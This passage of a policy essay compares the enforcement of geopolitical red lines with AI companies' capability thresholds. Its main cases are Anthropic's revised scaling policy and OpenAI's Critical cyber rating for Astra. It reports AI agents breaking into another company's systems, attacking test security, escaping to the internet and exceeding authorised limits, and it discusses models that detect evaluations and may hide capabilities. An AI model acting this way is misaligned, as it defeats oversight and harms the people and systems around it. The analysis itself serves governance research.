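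| Russian warning | What Ukraine or its suppliers did | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022: countries that interfere will face consequences they have never seen | Dozens of countries sent arms | Bombed depots and training grounds in Ukraine, not the countries sending arms |
| September 2022: Russia will use all available means to defend its territory, soon to include four annexed Ukrainian regions | Ukraine retook the city of Kherson in November | Withdrew its troops across the Dnipro river |
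| September 2022: longer-range American missiles would make the United States a party to the war | Ukraine first fired them in October 2023 | Putin called the delivery a mistake |
| May 2023: F-16 fighters would bring "colossal risks" for the West | The aircraft arrived in the summer of 2024 | Attacked Ukrainian air bases |
| September 2024: long-range strikes into Russia with Western missiles would put NATO countries at war with Russia | Ukraine fired American and British missiles into Russia that November | Loosened its published nuclear doctrine and fired a new intermediate-range missile at Dnipro |

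Ukraine liberated Kherson six weeks after Putin declared it Russian. In *Putin Has No Red Lines*, Nigel Gould-Davies, a former British ambassador to Belarus, concludes from this that a red line is almost never a fixed feature of a state's policy. What a government says, or even believes, it will not accept can change quickly as its priorities and risks change. The Taliban returned to Kabul in 2021, an outcome Western governments had spent two decades preventing until they decided they could live with it. On his account, Russia has only a set of options at any moment and a view of how risky each one is. A government that treats a declared line as real therefore gives the declarer a reason to exaggerate, and it forgets that escalation is dangerous for Russia too.

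Gould-Davies's argument also limits what anyone should infer from the table. If red lines are not fixed, Russia's failure to enforce a warning in 2022 does not guarantee that it would tolerate the same act in a worse year. Gould-Davies also relies on a threat himself. He wants the West to convince Russia that using nuclear weapons would certainly bring severe consequences, which is effectively a red line.

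The unenforced line in Syria made the American government warier of drawing others in public. *Rising nuclear fears spur debate over red lines in Ukraine war* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) quotes the policy analyst Monica Montgomery, who said in October 2022 that "Red lines is, I think, a very scary word in Washington" and gave Syria as the reason. The Biden administration warned Russia of "catastrophic consequences" if it used nuclear weapons, but kept the details of its response private. This wariness is a more modest effect than a general loss of credibility, and easier to document.

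Western and Ukrainian officials say they learned from Russia's inaction. In August 2024, after Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region, President Zelensky said the idea of Russian red lines had crumbled. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, said the next month that Putin had declared many red lines and had not escalated by attacking NATO members. CIA director William Burns was more guarded. He said the West should not let Russia's sabre-rattling intimidate it, but that there had been a real risk of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2022.

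The sequence in the table supports them up to a point. Each time Russia let a delivery pass, it became easier to argue for the next one. But the learning was slow. Almost three years passed between the invasion and the first long-range Western missiles fired into Russia, and some Ukrainians think the delay lost them the chance to win in 2023. Press's factors also mattered. When Biden lifted the limit in November 2024, American officials pointed to the arrival of North Korean troops on Russia's side, a change in the war unrelated to Putin's record of bluffing.

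Some of Russia's threats also worked. In March 2022 NATO governments refused to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and Biden said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. NATO governments have sent no combat units to fight. They supplied weapons in stages, each too small to justify a Russian attack on a nuclear alliance, in effect using salami tactics against Russia. Russia may also have retaliated in ways it could deny. Western security services blame it for a growing campaign of sabotage in Europe, including parcels that caught fire in cargo depots in 2024.

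Trump was more receptive to a later warning. In October 2025 Putin said that supplying Ukraine with American Tomahawk cruise missiles would bring a new stage of escalation. Trump had been considering Ukraine's request for them, but he spoke to Putin by phone and declined it the next day at a meeting with Zelensky. He said the United States needed its own Tomahawks and acknowledged that supplying them would be an escalation. Russia had by then failed to act on at least four comparable warnings, but the decision belonged to a different president, who wanted a settlement with Putin and had less interest in arming Ukraine.

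## How far the lessons apply to AI triggers

Governments have not agreed on an AI trigger, so there is no record of whether they would enforce one. But the companies that build the most capable systems have set thresholds for themselves since 2023. In 2026 two of them, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had to apply theirs. Their decisions are the closest evidence there is of how an AI trigger might work, although each company set its own threshold, judged whether it had crossed it and chose the response.

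### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready.

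Anthropic also hoped that crossing one of its thresholds would lead others to act, as campaigners now hope for international thresholds. According to its announcement of the policy's third version (Anthropic, 2026), it planned to use the evidence from a crossing to persuade other companies and governments. It knew that one company could not provide the strongest safeguards alone, and it expected the dangers to be obvious to everyone by the time those safeguards were needed.

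The third version took effect on 24 February 2026, without the pledge. One reason was that Anthropic had found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic had supported a laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic (2026) had reported similar trouble two weeks earlier with its threshold for automating AI research. It decided that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed judgements "more subjective than we would like".

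In the nuclear cases, governments often argued about evidence that inspectors collected from an uncooperative state. Anthropic had full access to its own models and still could not determine whether they had crossed a red line. It concluded that, with that uncertainty, it had a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

The other reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now promises to delay development in two situations, where a pause would lose it the least ground to competitors. Both involve what it calls "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons or AI itself. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case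 that the risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until it has done the same.

Later versions restored a little of what Anthropic had removed. By July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company had added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too. That is about as firm as Obama's remark that chemical weapons would change his calculus.

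*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes Anthropic's earlier commitment as a promise to pause both development and deployment. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it rewrote the policy openly, gave its reasons, and did so before it had reached the higher levels. Reagan's officials, by contrast, kept certifying that Pakistan had no bomb. But a promise to stop is useful only when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached.

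### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. In the framework's April 2025 edition, OpenAI committed to treating the Critical level as a trigger to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the standard for that level.

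In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in a different model, GPT-6 Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both developments as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards.

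The halt that followed was partial. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused certain training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back its largest run until 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said in the same post that the model's safeguards were good enough for release, so OpenAI was never officially over the line without a response ready. It began releasing the model two days later. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber capabilities at first, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

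OpenAI did several things that governments in the earlier cases did not. It disclosed a possible crossing within a day, and it made a finding that was bound to cause it trouble. It also added monitoring that increased computing overhead by about 20 percent, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56 percent of runs. But OpenAI ran those tests and judged the results itself, and it was rewriting the framework while it decided how to respond to a crossing. Nobody outside the company had the power to block the release.

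Another pause followed that month. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had used its own agents to look for ways out of its test environments and fixed the flaws they found. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, which both evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

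OpenAI also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI named this model as one it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI's broadest pause and its shelved release both followed something a model did, while Astra's Critical rating mainly led to stronger safeguards and a restricted release. A break-in is easier to act on than a rating, much as India's announced tests were easier for Clinton to act on than intelligence about Pakistan had been for earlier presidents. The drawback in both cases is that an incident happens only after something has gone wrong.

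Anthropic then delayed a model, although there had been no incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining, the long initial stage of building a model, would move from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, according to an Associated Press story in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Nothing in the February policy is known to have required the delay. A company that had dropped its pledge to pause therefore paused anyway, which counts against the harshest readings of the rewrite. It also means that the decision depended on the people in charge, who can decide differently next time.

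### The four weaknesses in AI triggers

Altman and Miller identified four weaknesses in the context of nuclear programmes and did not apply them to AI. The weaknesses carry over fairly well, though, and the wording of laws and company policies has examples of each.

Thresholds for computing power are the clearest case of an arbitrary line. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26. A model trained with slightly less than either amount is hardly safer than one trained with slightly more. This matters little so far, because crossing these lines only adds duties such as testing and reporting. If crossing one triggered a halt, a government would have to explain why it was stopping one model but not another trained with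 almost the same amount of computation.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI suggested basing shared thresholds on a different number, perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Models that predict text better have tended to be more capable at other things.

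The measure is exact, but the scale has no natural stopping point, and OpenAI did not propose one. Developers also compute it differently, since the result depends on which text the model has to predict and how the developer divides that text into units. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published figures came from its own internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.

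Benchmark scores can also be inflated by contamination, which happens when a model has seen the answers in training. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking skill, but OpenAI suspected contamination and built a private version from more recent flaws. A trigger tied to the public score might have gone off because of leaked answers.

"Autonomous replication" is an imprecise trigger. The scientists' 2024 statement would forbid a system from copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. If an AI system writes most of the code for its successor and an engineer approves each change after a quick look, readers would disagree about whether the engineer's approval keeps the system within the red line or has become a formality.

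Anthropic has tried to make such wording precise and has had to keep changing it. Its first policy included a threshold for autonomous replication that would have required stricter safeguards. In October 2024 it turned this into a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing. It also added a threshold for automating AI research, which it split in two the following March. In February 2026 it redefined the line as the point at which a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI systems improve, so in April Anthropic specified the second. In July it also excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles keep the overall pace from rising. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

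In November METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its data and interview its staff, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of help from AI. That sounds like the line in Anthropic's policy, but the baselines differ. METR compared the company with itself a year before, while the policy's February wording used the progress of 2018 to 2024. A government with a similar clause could conclude from METR's estimate that the company had crossed the line, and the company could answer that METR had measured something else.

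AI tests can also fail because a model may act differently when the situation looks like a test, whereas a uranium sample has the same enrichment level whether or not an inspector is looking at it. Anthropic wrote in February that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". The previous year, it had reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during evaluations that it thought it was being tested. A model could behave well only when it appears to be observed, or score badly on a dangerous skill that it has. Developers try to catch this by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. It therefore wants the first shared threshold to require companies to show that they can still monitor their models.

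A trigger is incomplete if people can make a system more capable by a route that the trigger doesn't cover. A limit on computing power alone leaves such routes open, just as a ban on reprocessing does if it allows enrichment. After a model has passed its tests, users can connect it to a web browser or a program for running code, or set many copies to work together. Developers can also train it to reason in steps, a gain that perplexity doesn't capture, as Pachocki concedes. OpenAI's description of Astra's abilities applies to a model "with the right tools and access". Anthropic repeats its tests for this reason, but in 2024 it lengthened the interval for retesting after such improvements from three months to six because frequent testing was crowding out thorough testing.

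| Possible trigger | Arbitrary? | Imprecise? | Unverifiable? | Incomplete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Yes | No | Partly; large data centres are visible, but what they run is not | Yes; better methods and tools add capability |
| Perplexity or a benchmark score | Yes | No, once everyone uses the same test | Yes, unless outsiders can run the test | Yes; a score covers only some abilities |
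| Autonomous replication or self-improvement | No | Yes | Partly; a model may act differently in tests | Partly; other abilities can be dangerous too |
| A break-in or escape by an AI system | No | A little | Partly; the company may be the only one to know | Yes; a dangerous system may not have caused an incident yet |

Each possible AI trigger has gaps, as each red line for Iran's nuclear program did. Combining several triggers would close some of the gaps, as the 2015 Iran deal did by combining several limits. An agreement on AI could use computing power to decide which models to test, use the test results to decide which models need safeguards, and require a model to be stopped immediately after an incident.

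### Who would decide, and who could block

At both companies, the people who determine that a threshold has been crossed also decide how to respond. Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" approve its risk reports and any plans based on them. Under the February policy, these officials need approval from the board and an independent trust only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with rivals' riskier models. The board can also change the policy. OpenAI has an internal advisory group and a board committee that oversees its safety decisions. It also reserved the right, in the 2025 edition of its framework, to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies can revise their thresholds even faster than Congress weakened the Glenn Amendment, which took two months after Clinton applied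 it.

Amodei now wants a law that takes some of these decisions away from companies. He rejects a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, he proposes requiring tests by a government or third party and allowing authorities to stop models that pose unacceptable risks. He would also require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

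The history of legal triggers suggests that a waiting period would hold up better than a power to block. If nobody acts, the model stays out of that work until the period ends. A power to block, like the petroleum clause on North Korea, works only if somebody decides to use it, and here the target would be a large company with customers, investors and political allies. Even a strong default can fail, depending on who can lift it. Reagan and Bush certified Pakistan year after year because they wanted the aid to continue, and an official who wanted a new model for the armed forces could sign a safety certificate for a similar reason.

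International triggers face more obstacles. The institution that Finland and Norway proposed would convene governments after a crossing, and each would then decide afresh. An automatic rule like snapback would avoid those new decisions, but governments would have to agree on it in advance, and it would probably have to let one member start a process that the others could not veto. The United States would be giving China a way to stop American companies, and vice versa. That is far more than either gave up over Iran, where the sanctions fell on a third country.

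The American refusal therefore goes beyond this president's opinions, although Trump's rejection of a "globalist scheme" in September was especially blunt. A year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. Most of the leading developers are American, so a trigger without the United States would not cover the systems that matter most. China could also cite the American position as a reason to stay out. The refusal leaves room for national law, but Anthropic complained in February that safety had yet to gain much traction in Washington.

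A government that halts its own AI companies also hurts its own country, and more directly than in most of the earlier cases. American sanctions on Pakistan hurt American wheat farmers, but they were aimed at Pakistan, whereas a halt on American AI companies would be aimed at Americans. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, if Chinese companies carried on, a six-week halt of the whole American industry would use up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost", and that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

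The size of this cost is uncertain. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, when the company had been listed on the stock market for only eleven days. One day's trading can have many causes, but investors evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster. A halt that applied to every competitor would cost each of them less, as both Anthropic and OpenAI argue when they ask for shared rules.

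### A threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to deter dangerous AI projects without any vote. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert interference in training, then launch cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. The three argued that the AI powers are already in this position because such projects are vulnerable to sabotage.

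They also wanted governments to make the arrangement more stable by explaining to each other which steps they would take and in what order, and by building large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. A project that worried its rivals could open itself to inspection. They were mainly worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one.

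The proposal avoids the veto, because any state with the means can act alone. But it depends heavily on where the line is, and several critics have focused on this. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress towards a dominant AI system is gradual and hard to see from outside. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was more sympathetic, argued that governments would have to draw the line earlier than an intelligence recursion, since by then they might have too little time to notice and respond. At RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, while this proposal threatens a preventive attack on a state that is still only building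 something.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed a perfectly sharp line, and that governments can reduce the ambiguity by talking to each other. Vague American warnings do seem to have kept Iran from building a bomb for many years. But Iran still enriched uranium to 60 percent under those warnings, and a state that advanced its AI just as gradually might finish before anyone struck.

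The campaign against Iran's enrichment plants is a closer comparison than nuclear deterrence between superpowers, the comparison the proposal uses. It also offers some evidence about what sabotage achieves. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them within about a year. It responded to the 2021 explosion there by raising its enrichment level. The 2025 bombing did far more damage, but Iran then shut inspectors out of the plants.

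Threats of sabotage may still deter states. They might have kept a state from starting a project, and such successes leave little trace. But this history suggests that a state under attack will try to hide its work, so sabotage would make a line that is already hard to verify even harder to verify. Even the first steps of a sabotage campaign between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, would also carry a risk of war that Israel did not face when it attacked Iran.

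### Where AI differs from weapons

Schelling's account of threats assumes that the other side can choose whether to cross the line. Iran knew it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, because it had set up the machines to do so. A company that trains a large model often learns what the model can do only after training, and may keep learning for months. OpenAI already had Astra when it evaluated the model and concluded that it might be Critical. A threat to respond once a model has a capability cannot make a company stop just short of it, because the company doesn't know where that point is.

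Companies do choose the size of a training run, whether to give a model access to the internet and when to release it, so governments could attach their threats to those decisions instead. Amodei's proposal tends toward this approach, since companies would have to assess the risks before they trained a frontier model or used it internally. But these decisions are poor measures of danger, and companies discover the capabilities that measure it best only late.

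Governments also have less time to respond to AI. Iran took eleven years to go from 20 to 60 percent enrichment. OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capability in February 2026 and declared Astra Critical in September. At that pace, most of the responses in the nuclear cases would have come several models too late, as would the agreement on AI risks that Guterres wants within a year. An incident like the ones at OpenAI leaves hours or days for a decision, so a government could respond in time only if its officials already had the authority to act.

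A crossed AI red line may also be harder to undo. A trained model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, are stored in a computer file that anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run. Ships could carry away Syria's declared chemicals, but nobody could collect every copy of a file. Some developers publish their weights, and a thief could publish those of others. Anthropic cites a RAND assessment that protection against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". A halt can still prevent a company from training or releasing its next model, so a red line is most useful before the weights leave the developer's control.

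Other differences make enforcement easier. A government can regulate a company within its borders with fines, court orders and inspections, and the company can't retaliate with artillery, as North Korea could against Seoul. Companies also depend on their governments for permits, electricity, contracts and protection from foreign spies. Governments, in turn, increasingly want the models for their economies and armed forces, which could make them reluctant to enforce a red line, as the United States was with Pakistan in the 1980s. Still, most governments are in a much stronger position towards a company than the United States was towards North Korea.

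Building the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. A handful of firms in a few countries make nearly all of these chips and the machines that produce them. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, which gives it leverage over foreign developers that doesn't depend on the Security Council. That leverage weakens as developers learn to do more with fewer chips, or as China makes its own.

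The companies have also been more open than most parties that cross red lines. Syria concealed weapons for more than a decade, whereas OpenAI published its doubts about Astra the next morning. This openness is voluntary, and a company might stop disclosing problems if doing so brought a long halt. It would have less reason to stop if the rules gave it a way to end the halt. OpenAI resumed training after eleven days, once it had fixed the flaws it found. A law that imposes a halt could similarly specify what a company must show in order to resume. The deal with Syria included terms of this kind, unlike the Glenn Amendment.

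### When nothing bad happens

If a model passes a threshold and no disaster follows, people will say that the threshold was in the wrong place, and sometimes they will be right. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that seems crude today, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic's 2024 decision to downgrade its autonomous replication threshold also seems reasonable, since the company had concluded that the capability level it first chose did not call for stricter safeguards. If governments had tied an international halt to that threshold, they might have stopped the industry for little reason and found it harder to do so the next time.

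But the absence of harm can have other explanations. OpenAI released Astra with restrictions, so a quiet few months would be expected whether the threshold was too low or the safeguards worked. The harm may also come later. Iran's enrichment to 20 percent in 2010 caused no immediate harm, although it took the country most of the way to weapons grade. A threshold that gives early warning has to come before the harm, so an uneventful crossing is partly a sign that the threshold worked.

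Thresholds will therefore need revising, and OpenAI proposes that its limits "evolve" as confidence in safety techniques grows. To outsiders, an honest correction looks much like a company moving a line that has become inconvenient. They can more easily tell the difference if someone other than the company that crossed the line changes it, or if the company says before testing a model which results would lead it to move the line. Anthropic has published its reasons for each change, so outsiders can challenge them, but its board still decides.
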